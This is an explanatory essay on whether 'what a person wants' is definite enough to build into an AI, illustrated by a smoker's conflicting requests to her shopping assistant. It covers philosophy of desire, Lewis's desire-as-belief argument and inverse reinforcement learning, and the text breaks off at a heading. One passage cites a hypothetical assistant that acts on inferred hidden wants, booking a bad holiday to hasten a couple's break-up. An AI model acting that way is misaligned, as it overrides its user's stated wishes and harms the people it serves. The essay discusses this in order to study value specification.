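# Is "what a person wants" a coherent enough concept to build into an AI system?

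## The question and its terms

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act in keeping with what people want. The phrase "what people want" comes from ordinary speech. People apply it to one another all day and mostly agree about it, yet nobody has written a definition of it that a machine could follow in every case. Part of the difficulty lies with machines. Another part is much older and concerns wanting itself: whether the everyday notion is consistent and definite enough for any definition to capture. ("Want" and "desire" are interchangeable in what follows. Both mean the everyday state of being for something.)

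Suppose Dana is trying to quit smoking and has an AI assistant that can shop for her. In the morning she asks it to keep her from buying cigarettes. At 11 pm she asks it to order a pack. A friend would understand both requests. She wants to quit and she also wants a cigarette, and she made the morning request because she expected the evening craving. But the instruction "do what Dana wants" does not settle whether the assistant should place the order.

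People made requests like Dana's before AI assistants existed. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, described people who give a trustworthy friend authority over their cigarettes, and a smoker who grinds his down the waste disposal and three hours later is out looking for an open shop. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, expressed the helper's problem as "how do we decide which side we are on?" He distinguished such cases from ordinary changes of mood. A traveller who knows he will want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure his hotel room has a television, because he is content to let the later preference govern. Dana resembles a traveller who knows he will want to watch the film and therefore asks for a room without a television.

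Friends mostly side with a person's earlier request. Schelling observed that when someone who is trying to quit smoking begs for a cigarette, people may hand one over but feel guilty about it. American law, as he described it, sided with the later request. A client who had entered a weight-loss farm specifically to be kept there could still leave on demand, because nobody can make a binding contract with himself. Both practices are sensible, but they would lead the assistant to opposite answers. Schelling also did not think the friend was always right. Some attempts to quit are so likely to fail that giving in may be better than struggling, and a person who judges this while feeling no craving is not impartial.

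### Where the idea enters AI research

In April 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI system A as aligned with its operator H when A is trying to do what H wants it to do. In a later podcast interview (Filan and Christiano, 2021), Christiano gave this property a narrower name, "intent alignment".

The definition concerns the system's motive, not its success. If A believes that H likes apples and goes to buy some, A counts as aligned even if H prefers oranges, because A was trying to do what H wants. Christiano also expected an aligned system to try to find out what H wants. In deciding whether to ask, it would weigh how much the decision matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

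Neither allowance helps much with Dana. Her assistant has both of her requests on record and may understand perfectly well why she made each, so it has not mistaken apples for oranges. If it asks at 11 pm whether she really wants the cigarettes, her answer will reflect how she feels at 11 pm. We can't say that the assistant has misjudged what Dana wants until we define what a correct judgment would be.

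Christiano saw this gap. He called his definition extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear what it means for a machine to try, and said that "what H wants" is "even more problematic than 'trying'". He considered clarifying the phrase part of the alignment problem, and thought that without more clarity nobody could build an AI that tries to do what its operator wants.

Researchers have since named the target in several ways without settling on one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reports that people in the field commonly understand alignment as acting in accordance with human "preferences, values, or intentions", which can differ from one another. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes authors for rarely dealing explicitly with the difference between values and preferences, and notes that some also name desires and intentions. The essay *Human wanting* makes a related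 point, that when researchers say AI systems themselves "want" things, they are using a pretheoretical word by analogy from their familiarity with people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks something close to Dana's question about moral judgements. If a person's moral preferences change over time, which of them should the AI follow? The paper separates "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from thinking the information through, from changes that a designer might ignore. That distinction is reasonable, but it requires a view about what counts as a mistake, which the record of a person's changing answers does not provide.

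### Four questions in one

The question "Is what a person wants a coherent concept?" can mean at least four things, and answering "no" to one does not settle the others.

The question can be about whether the concept is consistent, which it is if the rules by which people apply the word "want" never contradict one another. Dana wants a cigarette and also wants not to smoke, but this does not make the concept inconsistent. A contradiction would require that she both wants a cigarette and does not want one, and nobody who describes her has to claim both. Philosophers call wants of this kind pro tanto, meaning that each counts in favour of something but other wants can outweigh it. A person's all-things-considered want is what she favours once all her wants are weighed together.

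The concept might still be inconsistent for some other reason. Suppose that speakers followed two rules, one that a person wants whatever she tries to get, and another that nobody wants a thing she would later be glad to have missed. At 11 pm the rules would clash over Dana. They would agree about Nora, a character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), who wants tea: she typically makes herself a cup, finds the thought of it pleasant and keeps coming back to it. Nora's want would be as definite as before, and an assistant could bring her the tea. (Philosophers disagree about which of these signs makes her state a desire; some say the disposition to act, others the pleasure or the judgement that tea would be good.)

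The question can also be about whether a person's wants fit together. Here the useful notion is preference, which always compares options, whereas a want can concern one thing alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A. She violates transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If she will pay a dealer ten cents for every swap that she prefers, three swaps bring her back to the stamp she started with, thirty cents poorer. Yet each of the three comparisons has a definite answer that anyone can write down, and the word "prefers" has its usual meaning throughout.

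The philosopher Donald Davidson would have disputed that last step. He held that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is part of the meaning of "longer than", so an interpreter must try to read people's preferences as transitive. If he was right, the concept is less separate from the person's wants than the stamp example suggests, but the two are still distinct. A rule that forbids cycles does not become contradictory because the collector seems to break it. Instead, "prefers" does not properly describe her, and it is doubtful whether there is any fact about which stamp she prefers.

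That doubt is about determinacy. It concerns whether there is a fact about what the person wants in the case at hand. Someone may be unable to say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes different reasons for this. She may already have a preference that a little reflection would uncover. Reflection might instead lead her to either answer, with nothing in her present state to settle which. Or the losses may be so different that no amount of thought would make them comparable. Where there is no such fact, her other preferences can still be fully consistent, and a programmer can represent the gap exactly by recording that she ranks neither outcome above the other.

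The last issue is specifiability, or whether anyone can state what a person wants precisely enough for a machine to compute or check it. Suppose a friend always finds Dana the right birthday present. There is a fact about what Dana would like, her wishes about it do not conflict, and nobody misuses the word "want", but the friend cannot write down the rule for choosing, and perhaps nobody can. A machine might still learn to pick good presents from examples, without a rule, as the friend did.

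In the 11 pm case, the concept seems to work, and Dana's preferences at the two hours plainly conflict. The harder question is whether there is a determinate answer to what she wants overall. Schelling thought that a person usually has something like an internal referee that weighs the changing wants of different hours evenhandedly. In cases like Dana's, he thought the referee was missing and no agreed system of weights covered both sides. If so, there may be no all-things-considered want for the assistant to find. The friend who refuses her the pack, and says that deep down she wants to quit, assumes that there is one. If the friend is right, the assistant's designers have to work out how to specify that want, but if Schelling is right, they have to choose a side, and more information about Dana would not make the choice for them.

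### Preferences, utilities and rewards

Technical work replaces "want" with terms that are easier to calculate with. The oldest is the utility function. Suppose a person's preferences over a finite list of options are transitive and complete, where complete means that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent. Then one can give each option a number, u, such that u(A) > u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. The numbers do not measure pleasure. They represent only the order of her preferences, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same ranking as 300, 20 and 1. Theorists need further information, usually the person's preferences among gambles, to make the sizes of the differences meaningful.

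No utility function fits the stamp collector, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no number is greater than itself. Two functions would describe Dana accurately, one for the morning, when "no pack tonight" scores higher, and one for the evening, when "a pack tonight" does. But they give the assistant no reason to use one function over the other.

Economists often infer preferences from choices and call them revealed preferences. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to raise a numerical score, use a similar pair of ideas. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in each situation; Dana's includes forbidding the purchase in the morning and requesting it at 11 pm. A reward function gives the score that an observer takes the agent to be trying to raise, so it is a hypothesis about what Dana is after.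 Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from the policy. How much behaviour alone can reveal about the reward function is a mathematical question.

People do not always choose the option they prefer, so the models allow for error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common allowance, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its expected utility. For two options with known outcomes it comes to

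P(A over B) = exp(βu(A)) / [exp(βu(A)) + exp(βu(B))]

where β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows she comes closer to choosing the higher-scoring option every time. With β = 1 and a gap of one unit between the options, she takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. Now suppose that Dana refuses cigarettes on half the recorded occasions and orders them on the other half, and that the model ignores the hour. With any β above zero, the best fit gives both options the same utility. It would give the same result for a woman who did not care whether she smoked.

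Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies this kind of model to language models such as those behind chatbots. In its standard form, paid annotators see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will judge better, often using the formula above to link scores to judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The training data therefore consists of judgements about text on a screen, which may not match anything that the annotator, or a later user like Dana, wants.

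Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that researchers turned to preferences because "human values" was too imprecise to put into a machine. They call this outlook preferentist. It holds that preferences represent people's values well enough, and that aligning a system with a person means having it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. They regarded this as the dominant practice in 2024 and argued against it.

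### What each kind of evidence can bear on

People easily mistake evidence about one of the four questions for evidence about another. For example, if people in an experiment choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, their wants may be inconsistent, or they may not have been paying close attention. Their choices are not evidence that the concept of wanting is incoherent, just as mistakes in addition are not evidence that arithmetic is.

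| Kind of evidence | Question it can bear on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical analysis | Whether the concept is consistent, and whether there is always a fact about what someone wants | How often real people's wants conflict |
| Mathematical results and formal definitions | Whether wants are specifiable, from behaviour or by an explicit formula | Whether the formula matches what people mean by "want" |
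| Choice experiments | Whether a person's wants fit together | Whether an inconsistent choice reflects the person's wants or a slip |
| Experiments in which people reconsider their choices | Whether an inconsistency was a slip, and whether there was a definite want behind it | Whether the second answer is more truly the person's own than the first |
| Annotators' answers in training data | Whether the answers express a definite preference or one made up on the spot | What the same people want outside the task |
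| Tests of language models | Whether a machine can apply the ordinary concept | Whether anyone can state the rule that it applies |
| Records of systems in use | Which of a person's wants a working system served | Whether that was what the person wanted, all things considered |

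## Philosophical analysis: what it is to want something

Schelling doubted that anything in Dana settles what she wants overall. Whether he was right depends partly on what a want is. If a want is a tendency to act, Dana's orders are good evidence of what she wants. But if it is a feeling or a way of seeing things, an assistant could keep a perfect record of her orders and still miss it.

### Five theories and a hard case

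Nora, who wants tea, shows all the usual signs of wanting, so we cannot tell from her case which of them is essential. A harder case is a man whose brain injury has removed every disposition to act but left his feelings intact. He enjoys sunny days and finds cloudy ones dreary. Does he want tomorrow to be sunny? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes five theories that each treat a single feature as essential to wanting, and they differ on both his case and Dana's.

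| Theory | To want something is to... | Dana at 11 pm | The man who cannot act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | have a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring it about | Wants the pack; still wants to quit if she would act on that without the craving | Does not want sun |
| Pleasure | have a disposition to enjoy its seeming to be so, and to dislike its seeming not to be | Wants the pack if the prospect pleases her; wants to quit if the thought of still smoking pains her | Wants sun |
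| Appearance of good | have it appear good to one | Wants the pack, even if she believes it is bad for her | Wants sun, if it appears good to him |
| Attention | keep noticing what seems to count in its favour | Wants the pack; wants to quit only if the reasons for quitting still come to mind | Wants sun, if his thoughts keep returning to its attractions |
| Learning | have one's representation of it drive reward-based learning | Depends on facts about her brain that her requests do not reveal | Depends on the same kind of fact, whatever he feels |

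The action theory is the most widely held. Its defenders include the person's beliefs in the definition because, if a tendency to bring something about were enough, a woman who stutters would count as wanting to stutter. The philosopher Dennis Stampe found a case that this definition still gets wrong. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and his nerves then make him serve that way. He does what he believes will produce the fault, but he does not want to double fault. Some defenders answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, and that the player's belief is not such a state. They can say that the man who enjoys the sun merely wishes for it, but that seems hard to accept, since most people would say that he wants it.

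The other theories have problems too. Pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, and an effect is distinct from its cause. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, although they probably do not represent anything as good. A football fan who wants her team to win is drawn to any news of the match, but the attention theory covers only attention to considerations in favour of winning. The learning theory, which the philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed, implies that a creature could want sunny days without feeling anything about them or tending to do anything about them.

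In Dana's case, the theories differ most over whether she still wants to quit at 11 pm, when she may not be thinking about it. Philosophers call a desire occurrent while it is playing some role in the person's mind and standing when it is not. Some hold that only occurrent desires are real. On their view, Dana may have only one want at 11 pm, and the assistant has to choose between what she wants at different times rather than between two wants she has at once. But standing desires explain things that are otherwise puzzling. If an advertisement for nicotine patches catches Dana's eye while she is ordering the pack, the natural explanation is that she never stopped wanting to quit.

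It is also hard to say which of Dana's wants is stronger. The usual measure is which one she would act on if she could satisfy either but not both. By that measure, her want for cigarettes is stronger at 11 pm and her want to quit is stronger at breakfast. But a parent who is too sleepy to do much for a child does not care less about the child's welfare. The want just has less influence on what the parent does for a while. If Dana's evenings are like this, the friend who says that deep down she wants to quit may be stating an ordinary truth about her.

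### When wanting and liking separate

An animal can have one of the features in these theories without the others. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue it. He uses quotation marks because he means particular brain processes, which are narrower than the everyday meanings. The main evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson reported in 1998 that rats deprived of this system stopped seeking food but still showed pleasure at sweet tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some drugs also cause pleasure without acting through the reward system. Such findings count against the view of the philosopher Carolyn Morillo, who identified pleasure, and therefore desire, with the release of dopamine.

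Addiction may separate the two in the opposite direction, with the pull growing as the enjoyment fades. If this has happened to Dana, she wants the cigarette badly on the action theory but hardly wants it on the pleasure theory. The theories then conflict about an ordinary smoker, not just an imaginary patient.

The split probably does not make the everyday concept inconsistent. The concept would be inconsistent if speakers believed both that craving something is enough for wanting it and that people only want things they expect to enjoy. But speakers probably do not hold the second belief, because smokers say "I want one and I won't even enjoy it", and other people understand them.

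The split does threaten determinacy. Holistic theories of desire, which give no single feature priority, require only that a person have enough of the usual features. Nora has all of them, but someone with half of them is a borderline case, like a man with thinning hair who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* (2025) that affective desires, which are bound up with pleasure and displeasure, are quite distinct from goals, and that many philosophers confuse the two. If he is right, Dana's craving and her plan to quit may be different kinds of state that share a name, and an assistant may have no common scale on which to compare them.

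### Three apparent contradictions

At 11 pm Dana might say "I want a cigarette" and a minute later "I don't want one". We can test whether these statements contradict each other by spelling both out and checking whether one still denies what the other asserts.

Dana's two sentences can both be true. In the first she reports a pro tanto want, and in the second she reports either her all-things-considered want or a further want, not to smoke. In ordinary speech, "I don't want to smoke" can mean either that she lacks a want to smoke or that she wants not to. A programmer who recorded each want as a single yes or no would have to discard one of her sentences, but only because that format can't represent both.

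Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta and does not want to marry his mother, unaware that they are the same woman. If "Jocasta" and "his mother" are interchangeable here, he both wants and does not want the same marriage. Most philosophers deny that they are interchangeable, because a want, like a belief, is about a state of affairs as the person conceives of it, and Oedipus does not conceive of Jocasta as his mother. We can still say of the woman herself that he wants to marry her and also wants not to marry her. On this reading, he has two wants that no decision about the wedding could satisfy together. They conflict because he is ignorant of a fact, and we can describe his state without contradiction.

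The Oedipus case does make it harder to specify what a person wants, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Nora, who wants tea, might deny having got what she wanted if the tea were very stale, laced with arsenic or brought by a robber. She never listed these exceptions, and no list would be complete. Similarly, an assistant that knows Jocasta is Oedipus's mother and arranges their wedding satisfies his want as he would have stated it. The objection that he would not want this if he knew relies on the idea of a reflective want, which needs its own definition.

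The last apparent contradiction involves wants about wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as a desire for a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about a person's own desires. Dana may want a cigarette and also want that craving not to make her smoke. These wants don't contradict each other either, since one is about cigarettes and the other is about the craving.

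A second-order desire is often just a means to something else, so the assistant can't break the tie simply by siding with the want that Dana wants to act on, as Frankfurt's distinction seems to suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to yell at a drunken reveller outside, but wants not to act on this because the reveller might throw rocks at the window. That second-order desire has no special authority and matters only as much as protecting the window does. Dana's might likewise come from fear of what her sister will say. She could also have second-order desires on both sides, wishing at 11 pm that she could smoke without all this fuss. Jan Kulveit's *The self-unalignment problem* makes a similar point about alignment, arguing that bringing in preferences about preferences moves the conflict up a level, where a person may have many stable ways of fitting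 the two levels together. Choosing among them would require a reason that does not come from the ordering of the person's desires.

### Desire as belief

A more serious candidate for a real inconsistency comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice. Many people find it natural that to want something is to think it good. In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis expressed this idea mathematically, as the claim that a rational person desires a thing exactly to the degree that she believes it good, and tried to refute it. He was defending a view he took from David Hume, that desire moves us and beliefs only guide it.

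Let C(X) be how probable the person takes X to be, from 0 to 1, and let V(A) be how desirable A is to her, on a scale that also runs from 0 to 1. Let G be the claim that A would be good. The principle is then

V(A) = C(G)

Standard decision theory calculates V(A) by averaging the values of the different ways A might turn out, weighting each by its probability given that A is true, so it leaves out cases in which A is false.

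Lewis later gave a simpler version of the argument, which Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, set out. The principle has to hold however the person's beliefs change, so it must still hold if she becomes certain of A. Her credence in G is then what it previously was on the supposition of A, written C(G | A). Her V(A) has not moved, because the average already took A for granted. So V(A) = C(G | A). But V(A) also equals C(G), which gives

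C(G | A) = C(G)

This would mean that finding out A is true could never change her belief that A is good. No rule of rationality guarantees this, and ordinary evidence can make it false.

Take Dana, with A as "I quit" and G as "quitting would be good for me". Suppose that she begins by dividing her credence like this:

| | Quitting would be good | Quitting would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| She quits | 0.30 | 0.20 |
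| She goes on smoking | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Her credence that quitting would be good is 0.60. Counting only the cases in which she quits, it is still 0.60 (0.30 out of 0.50). If a good result scores 1 and any other scores 0, the desirability of quitting is also 0.60, so the principle holds.

Then she reads that the smokers who fail to quit are mostly heavy smokers, who would have gained most from quitting. She learns nothing new about how things would go if she quits, but her credence rises that, if she is one of those who go on smoking, quitting would have been good for her. The bottom row becomes 0.40 and 0.10, which brings her credence that quitting would be good to 0.70. The top row has not changed, so standard theory still puts the desirability of quitting at 0.60, while the principle requires 0.70. Weakening the principle to require only that the two numbers stay close or keep the same proportion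 does not help, since Hájek and Pettit note that such changes in belief can make them differ dramatically.

In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replies by replacing the degree of belief that a thing is good with its expected goodness, the probability-weighted average of how good it might be. If Dana calculates this over the cases in which she quits, it stays at 0.60 after she reads the article, as decision theory requires. Broome thinks followers of Hume and their opponents should both accept this version, which keeps much of what was attractive in the original. Hájek and Pettit instead keep the equation and let the claim G vary. If what counts as good depends partly on the person's own state of mind, a change in her beliefs can also change which claim her desire has to match. Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it too easy, because for almost any desire one can find some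 claim with a matching probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established views in ethics make goodness depend on the agent, so the matching claim need not be arbitrary.

Other critics reject the proof itself. *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) argues that it rests on an assumption that Lewis's own commitments refute. *Desire Expectation Invariance* identifies a false assumption that it calls Invariance, roughly that a thing's desirability does not depend on whether the person believes it to be true. The calculation for Dana makes a similar assumption, because it keeps the scale of desirability fixed while her beliefs change. If desirability measures how much better a thing would be than what she already expects, the article could change how desirable the thing is to her.

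Even if Lewis was right, his result would not show that the everyday concept of wanting is incoherent. The contradiction arises only if how much a person wants something must rise and fall, at least roughly, with how strongly she believes it is good. People who use the word "want" do not assume this. They readily say that Dana knows quitting would be good and does not want to do it. Lewis was arguing against a philosophical theory about rational people. His result does give designers reason to be cautious about asking people how likely an outcome is to be good and using their answers to measure how much they want it. A system that did this could misjudge people whenever their beliefs changed as Dana's did.

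### Patterns, or a false theory

These cases do not make the ordinary concept contradictory, but they leave open how much there is for it to describe. Interpretationists hold that a person has wants if attributing them to her makes sense of the whole pattern of her behaviour, and that wants are not separate items inside her head. Davidson, who thought interpreters must read preferences as transitive, took this view. Daniel Dennett developed a related one around what he called the intentional stance, in which one predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Because these predictions can fail, an interpreter cannot simply make up wants. But two interpretations may fit everything a person does equally well, and Dennett thought there need then be no deeper fact to decide between them.

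This account fits Dana's case. Almost everything she does makes sense if she wants to be a non-smoker and also craves cigarettes in the evening. Adding that overall she wants to quit, or that overall she wants the pack tonight, may not make her behaviour any easier to predict. If so, interpretationism would explain why her friends agree about so much but still disagree about what to do at 11 pm.

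Paul Churchland's eliminativism is more radical. He regarded everyday talk of beliefs and desires as a theory of how people work, and thought it might be false, as the theory of witches was. He argued that the everyday theory has hardly advanced in more than two thousand years, explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness, and fits poorly with brain science. If he is right, nobody has ever wanted anything, and "Dana wants a cigarette" is false rather than vague or borderline.

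The evidence about wanting and liking supports only a weaker conclusion. It shows that one everyday word covers processes that can occur separately, which is a reason to divide the concept. The discovery that "jade" names two different minerals did not lead people to conclude that jade doesn't exist. Carruthers, a recent critic of common-sense psychology, also rejects much less of it than Churchland does. He thinks the standard picture of decisions, in which beliefs and desires lead to intentions, gets much right but leaves out the part that pleasure and displeasure play in nearly every decision. Eliminativists also have to explain why the everyday theory works as well as it does. Someone who hears that Nora wants tea can predict that she will go to the kitchen, and few predictions from brain scans are as easy to make or as accurate.

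### The dispute among alignment researchers

Researchers on the forum LessWrong have debated much the same positions, focusing on what a machine could find if it tried to identify a person's wants. Charlie Steiner's *Humans aren't agents* starts with a thermostat that turns on a furnace whenever its sensor reads below a set temperature. We can describe the thermostat as wanting the house to be at that temperature. But if the vents to the upper floor are blocked, it does nothing about them, and behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs to be warm. Steiner thinks it would be a mistake to ask which of these it really wanted, because each description was useful in its own setting. A description that covers more settings becomes more mechanical, until the idea of wanting adds nothing to the explanation.

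He sees people in the same way. In the environment where humans evolved, he would behave like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. When offered Doritos, he behaves like someone who wants tasty food. If he were given heroin, the best predictions of his behavior would come from anatomy and chemistry. No single level of description contains his true values, so a program told to assume that humans are agents and to infer their values would have no unique answer to find. He adds in another essay, *The AI is the model*, that his wanting to go to the gym is not a specific state in an AI's most accurate model of the world. The AI can identify such a want only if it describes him at a suitable level.

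In the comments, Steiner accepts that people want things in the usual sense, by which he means that models that include wants are useful for predicting people. But he denies that a person's physical state picks out one privileged set of wants. One commenter objected that Steiner needed a notion of wanting even to explain why a badly built AI would be bad. Steiner replied that he could rely on what he wants in the ordinary sense, according to the several vague and fallible models of himself that he happens to use at the time.

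The same commenter made a stronger point about prediction. A weak chess player who could not predict any of Garry Kasparov's moves can still predict that he will beat a random opponent, because Kasparov wants to win and plays well. This is a good argument for Dennett's view that such patterns are real. It does not refute Steiner's main claim, because Kasparov at the board is an unusually easy case: he has a single goal, and everyone knows what would count as reaching it. Another commenter complained that the thermostat analogy leaves out people's ability to notice their own desires. Steiner mostly agreed, but thought that introspection is better at producing talk about wants than at ranking states of the world.

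Kulveit's *The self-unalignment problem* models a person as a set of parts with different motivations and a process that combines them into action. "What the person wants" could then mean what the parts want, what the process produces, or what a better process would produce, one that leaves no way to give any part more without giving another part less. These readings give different answers in Dana's case. One part of her wants the pack and another wants a life without smoking. The current process produces an order at 11 pm. A better process might produce a compromise she has never thought of, such as one cigarette on Saturdays.

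Kulveit gives examples of how each approach can go wrong. An assistant that serves the person's stated request to be more productive might make her stop caring about friends and art. One that serves the parts might conclude that a man who asked for help with a holiday secretly wants to leave his partner, and book them somewhere horrible to hasten the break-up. Even mathematically efficient ways of combining the parts involve choices that few people would endorse. Kulveit cites a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which shows that when a machine serves several parties with different beliefs, an efficient policy must over time give more weight to whichever party best predicts the machine's observations. If Dana's evening side expects her to relapse and her morning side does not, every relapse would shift weight to the evening side, a result Kulveit calls "somewhat cruel".

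Alexey Turchin went further and claimed that human values do not exist. He regards them as useful descriptions of behaviour, and compares them to the number of mountains in a range with several summits, which an observer may count as one, two or three depending on how finely she looks. This comparison supports a weaker claim, because even if the count depends on the observer, it would still be wrong to describe the range as a valley. Turchin also argues mainly against the idea that a stable, hidden set of preferences lies behind everything a person does. He finds momentary wants much easier to identify, and thinks he can tell from his cat's meows whether she wants food, a cuddle or an open door.

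A participant in a related discussion with Steiner replied to this kind of scepticism by arguing that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with her, and so no alignment problem to solve. The participant thought there plainly seems to be such a fact. This is a weak argument that the fact exists, because a person can treat herself as learning about something, and update her beliefs as though they were approaching the truth about it, even if the thing isn't there, as a discussion in *We don't know our own values* explains. Someone who doubts that wants are determinate can also accept the conditional and conclude that alignment is indeterminate wherever wants are.

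The reply works better against a complete denial that people want things. Anyone who warns that an AI might fail to do what people want must assume that people sometimes want something. Steiner's and Kulveit's arguments are compatible with that assumption, because they concern whether wants form one privileged and unified set. An assistant that pours Nora's tea down the sink has still failed her on their accounts. But their accounts allow that nothing about Dana makes one response to her 11 pm order the aligned one.

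## Mathematical results: whether behaviour determines what a person wants

Besides her two requests, Dana's assistant may have years of her orders, messages and cancelled appointments. These records do not determine what she wants overall unless the assistant also assumes something about how well she pursues it. Researchers have studied an extreme case in which an observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation, and even then the observer needs such an assumption.

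### Inverse reinforcement learning

In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer a reward function from behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they hoped to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines a reward function they could use to act well. They also expected a reward function to be a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy. A driver's policy covers every bend in every road, but a few numbers for speed, comfort and safety might account for most of the driver's behaviour.

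Suppose a driver takes the longer of two routes home. If she knows both and chooses well, something about the longer route appeals to her, perhaps the view. If she has never heard of the shorter one, we can't infer from her choice whether she likes the view. If she sometimes takes wrong turns at random, we need to see many trips to learn much about what she wants. The program therefore needs a behavioural model, a rule that connects a person's reward function to what she does. The usual models are perfect choice and Boltzmann rationality, which allows for random errors.

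How much a wrong model matters depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish imitating a person from finding out her preferences. A program that only has to drive like her can use a false account of her reasons if it drives well. Dana's assistant needs the true account because it has to decide whether to do something she will later regret.

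### Behaviour as a planner plus a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could work out a person's reward function and her irrationality together. They divide the person into two parts. Her reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner p is whatever turns R into behaviour, including all her foresight, forgetfulness and bias. Applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy π:

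p(R) = π

The observer knows π completely, so watching her for longer would add no information. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce π.

This requirement does not narrow down R at all. For any reward function R, let p be a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Then p(R) = π, so every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, including one on which Dana most wants to be struck by lightning.

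Armstrong illustrates the problem with a simple agent, H, in a world with three buttons. H presses button 0 every turn until an outsider presses a button marked X, then presses button 1 until the outsider presses X again, and so on. This is H's whole program. H might want to press button 0, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It might want to press button 1, with X releasing it from annoying social obligations. Or X might change which button H enjoys, so that H does what it wants throughout. A reader of Armstrong's essay asked why these accounts were more natural than a reward for pressing any button at all, and H's program doesn't determine the answer.

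Dana resembles H, with nightfall in place of X. Suppose she faces only two situations, morning and 11 pm, and in each she can either block the purchase or order the pack. She blocks the purchase in the morning and orders the pack at 11 pm. All five pairs below produce exactly this behaviour.

| Account of Dana | Planner | Reward in the morning (block, order) | Reward at 11 pm (block, order) |
|---|---|---|---|
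| Craving overcomes her | Picks the higher number in the morning, the lower at 11 pm | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Guilt holds her back | Picks the lower number in the morning, the higher at 11 pm | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| She never errs | Always picks the higher number | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| She wants nothing | Ignores the numbers; blocks in the morning, orders at 11 pm | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| She always errs | Always picks the lower number | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |

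Dana's friend holds the craving account. The guilt account reverses every sign in it, so that Dana wants to smoke and her morning request is the mistake. Somebody might hold that view of Dana, but the same reversal would be absurd for Nora, who would have to hate tea and keep making it by accident.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs in the table degenerate. If Dana never errs, her reward function just gives a point to whatever she does, and none of her actions could count as a lapse. If she wants nothing, she runs through a fixed routine, like H. If she always errs, she always does the worst thing available by her own standards.

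### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit the same facts, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing.

A program that contains a compatible pair needs only one more instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, to produce Dana's policy. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs require little more than the policy. For a Dana who never errs, the programmer adds a line that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a short loop that picks the action with the highest number. Adding two minus signs to that program gives a Dana who always errs. For a Dana who wants nothing, the programmer makes the planner return the policy whatever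 its input. Each of these programs is within a few lines of the shortest possible.

Adding two minus signs also turns any sensible account of Dana into its opposite, so a preference for short programs gives almost no reason to say that she is against smoking rather than for it.

The sensible account is probably longer than the degenerate ones, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. An account of a person's biases has to state how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, so a full planner would have to specify the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about mistakes also vary between observers. The psychologist Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different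 ways. Dana's policy does not record such judgements, so a program that includes them needs extra lines.

One could invent a programming language in which the right account of Dana is the single character 0, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to exclude such languages by requiring that basic steps like reversing a sign take little code. Occam's razor still fails if one counts a program's running time as well as its length. It also fails if one requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, because one can combine degenerate pairs, explaining Dana's mornings as a routine without wants and her evenings as perfect planning. But an editor's note to Armstrong's essay says that the proof applies only to Kolmogorov complexity. The note suggests, without showing, that machine learning's other ways of favouring simple models would fail too.

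### What the ignorance could cost

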